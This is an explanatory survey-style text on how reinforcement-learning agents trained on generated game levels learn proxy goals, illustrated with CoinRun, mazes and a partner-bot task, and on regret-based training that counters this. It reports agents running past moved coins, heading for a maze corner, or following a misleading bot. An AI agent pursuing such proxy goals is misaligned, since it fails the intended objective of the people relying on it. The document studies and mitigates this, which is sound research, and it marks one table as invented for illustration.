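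The Zelda agents trained on one human-made level scored 6.97 out of 8 on it, but on three of the other four levels they did worse than an agent pressing buttons at random. Agents trained on generated levels did better on new ones, but how much of that skill carried over to the human-made levels depended on the game. The table gives average scores as a share of the maximum, for the better of the two generator-based methods in each game. The generated levels have difficulty 1, and the human-made column pools all five levels.

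| Game | Training | Generated levels | Human-made levels | Random agent, generated | Random agent, human-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | Fixed difficulty | 63% | 62% | −9% | −5% |
| Zelda | Progressive | 66% | 29% | 3% | 1% |
| Boulderdash | Fixed difficulty | 28% | 14% | 12% | 4% |
| Frogs | Progressive | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Solarfox result comes from a single training run. In Frogs, agents that won more than half of the hardest generated levels won none of the human-made ones. Justesen and colleagues describe this as overfitting on a higher level, where an agent adapts to the distribution of generated levels rather than to particular levels.

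In one comparison of generated and human-made levels, 1,000 levels of each game were generated, and every level was reduced to a point on a two-dimensional map. The human-made Boulderdash levels all lay far from the generated ones, probably because the generator makes more varied, cave-like spaces. One human-made Frogs level begins with a river on the starting row, which the generator never produces, but the other four lay near a group of generated levels and the agents failed on them too. The Zelda levels formed a single group without outliers, yet the agents lost more than half their score. Closeness on such a map is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent will transfer.

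Watching the agents revealed habits that the scores did not. The Solarfox agents from progressive training hovered around the starting point to collect nearby gems, most likely because the easy generated levels had gems there. In Zelda, the agents fought well but only sometimes took the key and left. Justesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the mazes were too difficult or the agents had little motivation to pursue the key and the door.

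That ambiguity affects any test on levels from another source, because many features change at once. A low score might come from unfamiliar layouts, harder enemies or a proxy goal. Human-made levels can also share a regularity with the generated ones. The goal in Frogs is always at the top of the screen, so an agent that moves up without looking for the goal would pass this part of the test on either kind of level.

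Testing on several sets of levels, each less like the training set than the last, makes the result a little easier to interpret. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), a PPO agent trained on randomized two-by-two mazes did markedly worse as the four kinds of test maze became less like those it had trained on. A gradual decline like this is evidence that the agent's skill depends on features of the training mazes, though it doesn't show which ones.

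### One parameter at a time

To identify the feature, a researcher must be able to change it separately. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call whatever determines a level its "context" and distinguish two ways of specifying it. The context can be a seed, in which case the user cannot control what it produces, or a list of values that the user can set, such as the colour scheme, the friction of the ground or the number of enemies. They call environments of the second kind controllable. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 21 rely at least partly on seeds.

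When researchers can control only the seed, their only meaningful choice is how many levels to train on. They can train on one level, a small set or nearly all of them, then test on the generator's full output or a random sample of it. Kirk and colleagues write that testing on some held-out seeds after training on all the others checks for little beyond memorization. They still recommend this as the standard for reinforcement learning in general, because it is better than testing agents on their training levels.

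Controllable environments let researchers test interpolation and extrapolation separately. Suppose an agent trains on Leaper levels with two to five road lanes and two to five water lanes, in every combination. Testing it on levels with three of each is interpolation, because both values lie inside the training range. Testing it with seven road lanes and three water lanes is extrapolation along one factor, and testing it with seven of each is extrapolation along both.

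Suppose the generator links the number of road lanes to the number of water lanes, so that wide roads always come with wide rivers. A level with five road lanes and two water lanes then combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. It is the most useful of these tests for finding a link between two features, because if an agent can handle each value separately, nothing else would explain its failure on the new combination. They also point out that if the link is very tight, the agent can't learn from its training levels that the two factors vary independently. CoinRun is an extreme case, since its coin was always at the end of the course.

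The survey recommends reporting the score in each setting as the main result, with the gap between training and test scores as a supplement. The gap means little if the training and test levels offer different amounts of reward. The survey also advises designers to combine seeds, which supply variety, with adjustable factors, which make precise tests possible.

C-Procgen, the adjustable version of Procgen, makes such tests possible in all sixteen games. Tan and colleagues show how to set the minimum and maximum number of sections in Ninja. Setting both to the same number produces only levels of that length, so a researcher could train on two to four sections and test at three, five and six. The software can also report the values drawn for each episode, so a researcher can sort ordinary test scores by feature without changing anything. Each game step takes about 10% longer than in the original.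 Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they supply no evaluation protocol and that results will be hard to compare if every study chooses its own settings.

A test outside the training range often makes the task harder as well as less familiar. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), agents trained on 15 by 15 grids and were then tested on much larger mazes without further training. The paper's method solved more than half of the 51 by 51 mazes on average. At 101 by 101, its two versions solved 8% and 7%, and two other training methods solved 4%. The agents saw only part of the maze at a time and had to remember where they were, which would be challenging even for people in a maze that size. A researcher could separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity by training another agent on the larger mazes and using its score as a reference.

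*AMaze* (2024) describes a maze generator with adjustable numbers of clues, lures and traps, and tests agents for coverage in two ways. The first test runs agents through 18 mazes chosen to differ in these features and in complexity, and records both success and reward. The second presents every possible input to the agent one by one, which covers any situation that could arise in any maze. However, some of these inputs may never have occurred in training, so a wrong response to one of them may not matter in practice.

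*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) also reports results by feature, in this case for robot navigation. It describes agents' weaknesses as measurable properties of a house and gives the drop in success rate for each. For the agent DD-PPO, success was 28.5 points lower when few positions in the target room offered a view of the target. For another agent, Uni-NaVid, it was 37.3 points lower when the agent had to cover more of the shortest route before the target came into view, and 34.8 points lower when the route passed through more rooms. These two properties probably go together, so the drops may partly measure the same weakness. The paper controls for a similar overlap for DD-PPO by looking only at rooms where the target is hard to see. Among those rooms, success was 22.5 points lower in the ones without a view from the doorway.

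Testing an agent on levels made with different generator parameters cannot reveal a regularity that those parameters do not change. For example, lengthening a CoinRun course moves the end wall and the coin together, so an agent that ignores the coin would do just as well as one that looks for it.

### Searching for the worst level

An average score can also hide rare failures. If one level in 10,000 defeats an agent, a test on 1,000 random levels has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a researcher would need about 30,000 levels for a 95% chance of catching at least one. An alternative is to look for such levels deliberately, by solving

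worst level = the level c that minimizes E[ return of the agent in c ]

The average E is necessary because the agent's choices are partly random, so a single bad episode proves little. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes two search methods that DeepMind developed. The first is derivative-free optimization, which needs only the scores and no access to the network's internals. In outline, it proposes altered levels, runs the agent several times on each, and uses the scores to decide what to alter next. The second method trains another model to predict from experience which situations are most likely to cause a failure, then concentrates the testing on those.

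*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues) examined agents that navigated generated 3D mazes from a first-person view and matched human performance on average. By optimizing the structure of the mazes, the researchers found some, including surprisingly simple ones, in which the agents failed to reach the goal.

Kohli and colleagues report that random sampling almost never found mazes in which the agents had a high probability of failure. In such mazes, that probability stayed high even after the researchers removed many of the walls. Removing a wall can only open routes, so complexity alone is unlikely to explain why the agents failed in the original mazes.

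Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures transferred between agents, even ones with significantly different architectures, so the problem is not specific to one network. A bias in the distribution of training mazes would explain this, and the researchers were partly looking for such biases. But the agents might also have shared other features, such as the way they learned, and a list of failed mazes is not enough to identify the cause.

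*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2019) used the same approach on a simulated humanoid and on simulated driving, where it found catastrophic failures in minutes to hours instead of days. It also estimated how often the agents failed, which matters because one terrible level could be a rare case or a sign of frequent failures.

Searching for low scores can turn up impossible levels if the generator sometimes produces them. A search through Procgen's Jumper, for example, would soon find its faulty levels. A planner that tries to solve each level independently of the agent can filter these out. A search can also keep returning near-copies of one low-scoring level. Bhatt, Tjanaka and colleagues (2022) discuss quality-diversity methods, which instead collect many levels that do well on the search objective and provoke different behaviour in the agent. These methods may need a lot of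 compute, because they simulate the agent on each new level.

The search can find only levels in its candidate set. Searching all of CoinRun's seeds would turn up levels where the agent dies, but none with the coin in the middle. The search must be able to move the coin to detect whether the agent depends on the coin's position.

### Editing a single feature

Moving the coin while leaving everything else in place changes only one feature. The most informative design is to build each level twice from the same seed, with and without the edit, and run the same agent on both. The platforms, enemies and artwork are identical, so an average difference in behaviour must come from the edit.

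Changing only one feature can be hard. In the maze experiment with the gem and the line, the two objects also differed in how often the agent could see them. An edited object must be reachable and as easy to see as before, or the test will measure the agent's skill or perception instead.

The return alone does not show why an agent missed a moved coin, since the agent may have ignored the coin or died on the way. Suppose three agents play 1,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, then the same levels with the coin moved, and then the moved-coin levels again with the coin invisible. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

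| Agent | Ordinary levels finished | Moved coin taken | End reached without the coin | Neither | Invisible coin taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, seeks the coin | 940 | 920 | 20 | 60 | 540 |
| Skilled, runs right | 940 | 560 | 380 | 60 | 540 |
| Clumsy, seeks the coin | 580 | 560 | 20 | 420 | 330 |

The last two agents score the same on the levels with a moved coin, but they fail in different ways. The skilled runner reached the end without the coin in 380 levels, which indicates that it learned a proxy goal, while the clumsy agent usually died or got stuck. More practice might help the clumsy agent, but practice on ordinary levels would not teach the runner to look for the coin.

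A researcher should also record where each death occurred. An agent that passes the coin and then falls into a pit should be counted with those that ignored the coin, although it reached neither target. A death before the coin comes into view gives no evidence about the agent's goal.

The last column is the chance baseline, the number of coins an agent picks up only because they lie on its route. Without it, the runner's 560 coins might look like evidence that it was looking for coins more than half of the time. Let p be the share of moved coins that the agent takes, b the share it takes when the coin is invisible, and m the share of ordinary levels it finishes. Then

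(p − b) / (m − b)

is roughly how far the agent has come from ignoring the coin (0) to going for it whenever its skill allows (1). The runner scores (0.56 − 0.54) / (0.94 − 0.54) = 0.05. The clumsy agent scores (0.56 − 0.33) / (0.58 − 0.33) = 0.92, close to the 0.95 of the skilled coin-seeker. The baseline has to come from the same agent, as it did with the invisible coin in the original CoinRun experiments. The formula also assumes that a moved coin is about as hard to reach as the end of the level, so it underrates an agent if many coins lie on high ledges.

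The right baseline depends on the set-up. In the small mazes with coloured lines, it was about 20%. When a test offers two visible objects and records which one the agent reaches first, an agent with no preference would choose each about half the time, provided neither is systematically closer.

Changing one feature at a time can still miss a dependence if the agent has two cues for the same thing. Suppose an agent recognizes the end of a course by either the tall wall or a change in the ground. Altering only one of these would leave its behaviour unchanged. Both must be removed together to reveal the dependence, and the number of such combinations grows quickly with the number of features.

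## Randomizing the regularity inside the generator

The edit that exposes a proxy goal can also be used during training. If a generator always puts the coin at the end of the level, its programmer can make it place the coin at random instead. Running right then no longer earns the same reward as collecting the coin, so training begins to favour agents that look for the coin. The programmer has to decide where the coin may go, how often to move it, and how to make sure the character can still reach it.

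### A generator with a movable coin

The following pseudocode adds a movable coin to a platform game. It moves the coin from its usual place in a fraction q of levels, so q = 0 gives the original game and q = 1 moves the coin in every level.

```
make_level(seed, q):
    rng = random numbers started from seed
    repeat:
        level = build_course(rng)        # everything except the coin
        reachable = search(level.start)  # all cells the character can get to
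    until level.end is in reachable
    coin = level.end
    if rng.uniform(0, 1) < q:
        spots = empty cells in reachable, with ground below, except the start
        coin = random choice from spots
    put the coin in the level and return it
```

The search begins at the starting cell and adds every cell reachable from it by a step, a jump or a fall. It repeats this from each new cell until it finds no more. If the search doesn't reach the end of the course, the program discards the course and builds another. It places the coin last so that a seed produces the same course for every value of q, and a researcher can compare an agent's behaviour with and without the coin moved.

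A coin's position can be randomized in several ways. Suppose the first half of a course is flat ground with 50 possible spots for the coin, and the second half has stacked platforms with 150. Choosing uniformly among the spots puts the coin in the second half 75% of the time. Shah and colleagues avoided this by choosing only the horizontal position at random and dropping the coin there. But if the drop starts at the top of the level, the coin can never land under an overhang.

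### How much randomization was enough

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the training levels. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin (about 2,000 of the 100,000 in their standard set-up), the agents were far less likely to run past a moved coin at test time, and larger shares helped further.

An agent that ignored the coin would have lost very little reward in this training. In an earlier test, a script that only ran and jumped to the right picked up a moved coin in about 55% of levels. If the same holds here, a skilled agent that runs right misses the coin in 45% of the 2% of levels where it has moved, and so loses about 0.9% of the available reward.

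Such a small loss can still change the agent. Whenever it runs past a coin and gets nothing, its actions have a large negative advantage, and PPO makes them less likely. Going to the coin doesn't reduce reward in the other 98% of levels, where the coin is at the end anyway, so nothing else in training discourages it.

Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every level, drawing it from a range between x% and 100% of the level's length in steps of 10%. An agent trained on the rightmost 20% would therefore have seen coins at 80%, 90% and 100%, with the coin short of the end in about two-thirds of its training levels. At test time, this agent collected coins anywhere in the level. The team's recordings, *coinrun videos*, show it still dodging monsters and obstacles. For the agent trained with the coin only at the end, the episode eventually times out with no reward.

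In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents scored better on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. The team found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was an imperfect proxy as soon as the cheese could be elsewhere.

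| Experiment | Position in training | Result with the object anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Random in 2% of levels, at the end in the rest | Far fewer missed coins, and fewer still with more randomization |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | Within the rightmost 20% in every level | Agents collected the coin |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Within a region of size 1 to 16 at the top right | Gradual improvement, with the corner as a proxy until the region was large |

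### Why the maze needed more

The three experiments tested different things. The agents in the 2% experiment had trained on a few levels of the same kind as the test levels, with the coin anywhere on the course. Their improvement shows that agents can learn to handle a case that is rare in training. The agent in the 20% experiment had never seen a coin in the first four fifths of the course before it was tested with coins there, so its success is stronger evidence that it had learned to go for the coin. The maze agents were also tested on positions outside their training range, and they did worse.

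One likely reason is that following the proxy loses less reward in the maze than in CoinRun. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and doesn't turn back gets nothing. A maze agent can go to the corner first and then fetch the cheese from a few squares away. With a discount of 0.999 per step, 20 extra steps reduce the reward by about 2%. Training on a small region therefore gives the agent little incentive to stop heading for the corner, as long as it reacts to cheese nearby.

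The size of the region matters for the same reason. In a maze of 25 by 25 squares, a 5 by 5 region covers 4% of the area, and even a 16 by 16 region covers only 41%. The agent trained on the 5 by 5 region still partly learned the intended goal. In tests by Mini and colleagues, it usually chose the cheese over the corner, but less often when the cheese was far away.

The view may also matter. The CoinRun screen follows the character, so a coin a few steps ahead looks much the same at 30% of the course as at 90%. The maze agent sees the whole maze in a fixed frame, so cheese at the bottom left appears in a part of the image where the agent never saw cheese in training. The convolutional layers can respond to it there, but the later layers have separate weights for each part of the image, and placing cheese only in a corner region during training leaves the weights for the other parts untrained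 on cheese. No one has tested this explanation directly, but one way would be to use a maze game with the view centred on the mouse.

The results therefore suggest that the required amount of randomization depends on how much reward the proxy loses in the altered levels, and on whether those levels resemble the ones the agent will face later. They don't support a general rule such as "2% is enough".

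### CoinRun-Platforms

The paper that introduced CoinRun also introduced CoinRun-Platforms, a variant with several coins placed randomly across platforms. This was before anyone had moved the coin in the original game. Cobbe and colleagues used the variant to check whether their findings about memorization held in another game, and did not present it as a remedy for CoinRun's fixed coin.

Under these rules, ignoring a coin greatly reduces the reward. An episode ends only when the character dies, time runs out or the agent has collected every coin, and the last coin brings a bonus of 9. In a level with eleven coins, the full reward is 20, but an agent that leaves one coin behind earns 10. An agent that habitually runs right would therefore lose at least half of the reward in most levels of that size, even if it picked up nearly all the coins on the way.

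The random placement did not prevent memorization. After 2 billion steps on 100 levels, agents averaged 14.04 on those levels and 2.22 on unseen ones. With 6,400 levels the gap nearly closed, at 11.71 and 11.38, and with an unlimited supply agents scored about 16 on both. Cobbe and colleagues kept training in the unlimited setting until the average reached 20, which they considered close to the best possible. An agent can memorize the coin positions in a hundred levels just as it can memorize the pit positions, so a generator needs to vary the coin position and also produce many levels.

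### The coin in the official benchmark

CoinRun-Platforms is not among Procgen's sixteen games. It remains in the original CoinRun code, which OpenAI has since archived and does not expect to update. When OpenAI rebuilt CoinRun for Procgen, it stopped painting the agent's velocity onto the image but kept the coin at the far right.

The official version still appears to fix the coin's position. Shah and colleagues described the fixed position as the default in 2022. When Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, checked OpenAI's Procgen code in January 2026, the last change was dated 3 January 2024. There is no sign that OpenAI adopted the movable coin between 2022 and that change. Other software also uses the fixed coin. The *Procgen* documentation page for EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of a game in parallel, lists Procgen 0.10.7 as its codebase and compares EnvPool's images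 with reference images from a test suite.

The published experiments that move the coin therefore use modified copies of Procgen. Langosco and colleagues released their own version with changed CoinRun, Maze and Heist games, and Shah and colleagues altered CoinRun separately. CoinRun scores from the official package still measure performance on levels where the coin is at the end of the course.

If the default changed, new scores would no longer be comparable with several years of published ones. An optional setting would avoid this.

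### Regularities that remain

A designer can randomize a feature only after noticing that it is constant. Shah and colleagues say a core difficulty is anticipating every relevant kind of variety before a system is deployed. They note that developers have often missed such patterns even in image classification, a comparatively simple task. One skin-lesion classifier, for example, was more likely to label an image malignant if it contained a ruler.

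Episode length can also be a constant, though it does not look like a feature of a level. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world where the agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn no points. One group of agents trained in 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In 200-step test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters early, but they kept collecting shields and picked up fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps.

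Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes. The fix changed only the episode length, which a designer might have chosen just to save computing time. It worked because longer episodes included periods without monsters, when preferring shields meant collecting fewer apples.

In another 3D environment that was already heavily randomized, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed every episode. Five spheres have 120 possible orders, so the agent couldn't rely on one. The terrain contained generated obstacles. A partner bot knew the order but sometimes dropped out partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember its route.

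During training, the bot had always been right when it was present. Shah and colleagues replaced it with one that always went to a wrong sphere, and the agent followed it anyway. The agent scored far worse than a random policy, although it observed each negative reward as it came. The team that had built the agent suggested training with a wider range of partner bots. Randomizing the goal had removed one regularity, but following the reliable bot was still the easiest way to earn reward.

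New placement rules can add other regularities. The pseudocode above puts exactly one coin in every level, always on the ground and within reach, so an agent could learn to ignore anything coin-like in mid-air and then fail in a generator that hangs coins above gaps. If the reachability search assumes shorter jumps than the character can make, the coin never appears on the harder ledges, and if it assumes longer jumps, some levels are impossible. The search above also ignores moving enemies, so it can accept a spot that an enemy blocks.

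### The best action must stay inferable

Randomization can also go wrong by hiding information the agent needs. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose a condition for benchmarks with varied levels: a single policy should exist that is optimal in every training and test level. If R_θ(π) is the return of policy π in level θ, there must be a policy π* such that

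R_θ(π*) = max_π R_θ(π) for every level θ

The condition is easy to take for granted because it holds automatically in image classification. A photo of a dog is still a photo of a dog after its brightness changes, and its correct label doesn't depend on the previous photo. Changing CoinRun's background textures is also harmless because the best jump stays the same.

The condition fails if the generator varies something that affects the best action but that the agent can't detect. For example, a level might have two identical doors with a reward of 10 behind one of them, chosen at random by the seed. If the agent may open only one door, some policy earns 10 in any single level, but no policy averages more than 5 across all levels, because the screen doesn't show which door is right.

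If each level also has its own background, an agent with 100 training levels can memorize which background goes with which door. It would score 10 in training and 5 on unseen levels. More training levels would make memorization harder and so close the gap, but the agent would still have no skill to learn. Zhang and colleagues deliberately built mazes like this, flipping the value of objects at random to measure memorization. To teach a skill, a designer would have to mark the correct door with a sign.

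Irpan and Song give the example of a simulated robot whose designer varies gravity or friction from level to level. The robot's observation contains the positions and velocities of its joints at one moment, which don't reveal how strong gravity is. The best action depends on gravity, so a policy that reacts only to the current observation can't be optimal in every level. Irpan (2019) says in *Recent RL Papers I've Worked On* that a designer who changes the dynamics should make the change observable to the policy.

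The designer can add the value of gravity to the observation, although Irpan and Song consider this impractical in general. One group trained a policy with the true value, then trained a second model to estimate that value at test time from recent states and actions. Another gave the policy a memory, and it learned to work out the physics from its own experience. Showing the agent the last four frames is enough in some Atari games. Each option changes the set of policies the agent can learn, which makes results from different studies harder to compare.

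A moved coin creates the same difficulty whenever it is off screen. This matters little in CoinRun, because an agent that sees no coin can reasonably keep going right. In CoinRun-Platforms, the coins may lie in any direction, so an agent seeing a level for the first time has to search, while one that knew the level would go straight to them. No single policy can match the best route in every level, so the principle, read strictly, fails there. Irpan and Song accept that a policy with the best average may be good enough if the aim is robustness. Designers who scatter goals more widely should therefore expect lower scores than the best route would allow. They should also give the agent a memory, as Cobbe and colleagues did in CoinRun-Platforms, before concluding that it has failed to learn the goal.

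A benchmark can meet the principle and still leave a proxy goal in place, as the original CoinRun does. It meets the principle because a policy that goes for the coin is optimal wherever the coin is. Irpan and Song note that even when a benchmark meets the principle, a policy with the best possible training score may not be the best across all levels.

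## Training methods that seek out or make up for rare exceptions

Programmers can remove a regularity they have noticed, such as a coin that never moves, but unnoticed ones are harder to remove. A generator with many varied features may break such a regularity in a few of its levels, but ordinary training draws levels at random, so the agent may see too few exceptions to learn from them. Some training methods search for these exceptions and give the agent more practice on them. Others use information from outside the game, such as a person's answer to a single question or the actions of an expert who takes over at difficult moments.

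*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, provides the theory behind the first approach. They prove one theorem about ordinary training and another about training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible performance, then test both in small mazes.

### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by how well policies that are optimal for the proxy goal do on the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there never penalizes an agent for following the proxy. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible intended return by more than some amount C, with returns scaled from 0 to 1.

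In a maze, for example, the intended goal might be to reach the cheese and the proxy goal to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the same shortest route leads to both, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, the level is usually distinguishing, because an agent can go to the corner, stay there and earn no reward. The exception is a maze where walls cut the cheese off. Every policy then earns zero, so the level is non-distinguishing.

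α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and β is their share in later use. In the first CoinRun experiments with a moved coin, α was 0 and β was close to 1. Goal misgeneralization is a particular risk when α is near 0 and does the most damage when β is near 1.

Both theorems concern how far a policy falls short of the best. The expected regret of policy π in level θ is

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

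where V is the average return. If the best policy gets the coin in 90% of attempts at a level and the agent gets it in 30%, the agent's regret is 0.6. In an impossible level every policy has a regret of 0.

### A near-perfect score can hide a proxy goal

Ordinary training aims to maximize average return over the training levels. Real training never reaches the maximum exactly, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues model it as finding some policy whose average return is within a tolerance ε of the best. By Theorem 1, if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in later use. That policy's return on the intended goal is more than β·C below the best possible.

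The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level and, in distinguishing levels, loses more than C of the intended return by doing so. By definition, the policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. In a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1, the whole range of returns. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance.

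CoinRun gives a feel for the sizes involved. The following is illustrative arithmetic, not a result from the paper. Suppose an agent ignores the coin but still touches a moved one with probability b because it lies on the route. If training moves the coin in a share α of levels, the agent loses

α · (1 − b)

of the maximum return. With α = 0.02 and b = 0.555, the score of the script that only moved right, this gives the loss of about 0.9% estimated earlier. If every coin moved, the same agent would lose 44.5%. A training run with a tolerance of 1% could end with this agent, and one with a tolerance of 0.5% could not. The calculation ignores discounting and levels in which the agent dies. It also shows that α ≤ ε is a sufficient condition and not a necessary one. Here α is twice the 1% tolerance, but accidental coins keep the loss below it.

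Theorem 1 establishes only that the nearly optimal policies include one that ignores the coin. They also include one that collects it, and the theorem does not determine which of the two a given run will find. It is therefore consistent with the finding by Langosco and colleagues that moving the coin in 2% of levels made agents far less likely to run past it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they describe the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model the inductive bias that decides the outcome. Researchers also cannot know the tolerance ε before training, because it stands for everything that keeps a real run from finding the best policy.

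### Training against the worst mix of levels

The alternative objective is minimax expected regret. An adversary looks at the agent's policy and picks the mix of levels Λ on which its regret is highest, and training looks for the policy that does best under this treatment:

min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ)

Theorem 2 states that any policy within ε of this optimum gets a return within ε of the best possible on the levels it encounters later, whatever the mix of available levels. The theorem has no condition on α.

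A policy that plays every level optimally has zero regret on all of them, so the minimum in the formula is zero. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε against the worst mix the adversary can choose. The later mix can't be worse than that one, so the policy's regret on it is also at most ε.

An agent that runs past coins could not meet this standard. The adversary would concentrate on levels where the coin lies off the agent's route, and the agent's regret there would be close to 1, however rarely the generator made such levels. The paper also proves the converse, that a policy within ε of the best on every possible mix of levels is within ε of the minimax optimum. If the adversary finds only a mix within δ of the worst, the guarantee weakens to ε + δ.

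The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level. A CoinRun agent sees only the area around its character, so some regret may be unavoidable. The guarantee then loosens by the difference in unavoidable regret between the adversary's levels and the levels used later.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how choosing levels to maximize regret can stall training. In its example, some levels are T-shaped mazes with the goal at the left or right end, and the agent can't see which. The right choice earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so an agent that guesses averages 0 and has a regret of 1 that practice can't reduce. The other levels are ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9, so their regret never exceeds 0.9. An adversary that maximizes regret ends up choosing only T-mazes, half with the goal at each end, and the agent may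 never learn to solve an ordinary maze.

Their remedy, ReMiDi, starts with the usual game between agent and adversary. It then freezes the agent's behavior in the situations that arise in the chosen levels and starts a new game on the remaining levels, repeating this until it has covered every level. The agent keeps its guarantee on the hardest levels and improves on the rest. ReMiDi clearly outperformed standard regret-based training in settings with a lot of unavoidable regret, but going through every level is infeasible for a large generator. Beukman and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

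### How the methods choose levels

Methods that let an adversary pick the training levels are called unsupervised environment design. An adversary that looks for levels where the agent earns little reward will favor impossible ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in a maze game where 18% of the ordinary generated levels had unreachable cheese. In most runs, such levels came to make up about 80% of the adversary's selection, and the agents failed even on ordinary mazes. The adversary can instead look for high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's reward. This avoids impossible levels, where regret is zero, and levels that the agent already plays well, where it is small.

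Regret depends on the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. PAIRED, a method that Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates regret with a second agent. One network builds levels, and two others, the protagonist and the antagonist, play them. The estimated regret is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The level builder and the antagonist train to increase this difference, and the protagonist trains to reduce it.

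Suppose the protagonist runs past moved coins and the antagonist collects them. The difference in their returns is large in levels with a moved coin and about zero in ordinary ones, so the level builder learns to move the coin more often. But if both agents run past the coin, the difference is zero and the builder isn't rewarded for producing more such levels.

Robust prioritized level replay does without a level-building network. It keeps a store of levels, called a buffer, and alternates between two steps:

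1. The generator makes a batch of new levels. The agent plays them without learning, the program estimates its regret in each, and the levels with the highest estimates go into the buffer.
2. The program draws a batch from the buffer, with a preference for high regret. The agent plays these levels and learns from them, and the program updates the estimates.

Once the agent has learned to find the cheese in a maze, its regret there falls and other mazes take that maze's place. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, the buffer held 4,096 levels and the agent learned in about one cycle out of three. Because every level in the buffer comes from the original generator, replay can concentrate on exceptions but can't create new ones.

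ACCEL, the method from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, adds a third step. After each batch of learning, it makes small random edits to the levels just played, such as adding a wall or moving the agent's starting point, and estimates the regret in the edited levels. This can turn a single maze with the cheese away from the corner into many similar ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues combined replay and ACCEL with two ways of estimating regret. The practical one subtracts the current policy's average return in a level from the highest return achieved there during training. If the agent once found the cheese by chance and earned 0.98 but now averages 0.05, the estimate is 0.93. If it has never found the cheese, the estimate is 0, whether or not the maze is solvable.

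The other estimate uses the exact best return, which a program can calculate in a small maze. If the shortest route to the cheese has d steps and the discount per step is γ, the best return is γ^(d−1). For 21 steps and a discount of 0.999, that is about 0.98. In a maze with keys and chests, the program checked 21,600 possible orders of collection. Few real games allow an exact calculation, so the exact version shows what a better estimator might achieve.

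### Results in three mazes

The researchers built three games modelled on the earlier maze experiments. Each maze is 13 by 13 squares, and each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The agent sees the whole maze as a stack of grids filled with zeros and ones.

- In the corner game, the cheese is in the top left corner in ordinary levels and anywhere in distinguishing ones.
- In the dish game, ordinary levels have the cheese on a dish, and distinguishing levels place the two independently. Touching either one ends the episode.
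- In the key game, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing ones have 10 keys and 3 chests. Only opening chests earns a reward.

The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10% and also trained agents at 0% and 100%. They trained each agent for 200 million steps, or 400 million in the key game, and tested it on 256 distinguishing levels. The baseline, domain randomization, drew training levels at random from the mix.

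| Game | Share of distinguishing levels that random sampling needed | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | About 10% | All succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Dish | About 1% | Succeeded at shares where random sampling failed |
| Keys | About 10% | Succeeded at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling |

The baseline agents that failed had learned the proxy goal. They still earned high returns on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

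ACCEL with exact regret was the strongest combination and worked in all three games at every positive α. At the lowest value, 0.001%, only about 16 of the roughly 1.6 million new levels generated in a run of the corner game were distinguishing, assuming each of the 256 parallel copies of the game received one new level per cycle. ACCEL's edits increased that number. In nearly every set-up, distinguishing levels made up a larger share of the levels the adversary chose than of the underlying mix.

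Some of this advantage could have come from the amount of training, so the researchers trained with random sampling for longer in the dish game. With α at 0.1%, it gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps, which fits Theorem 1 if longer training lowers the tolerance ε. The gains were smaller at lower values of α. Even after 1.5 billion steps, random sampling did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. Regret-based methods need more computation per learning step, because the agent also plays some levels only to measure its regret. A run took about 80 minutes in the corner and dish games, compared with 40 for random sampling.

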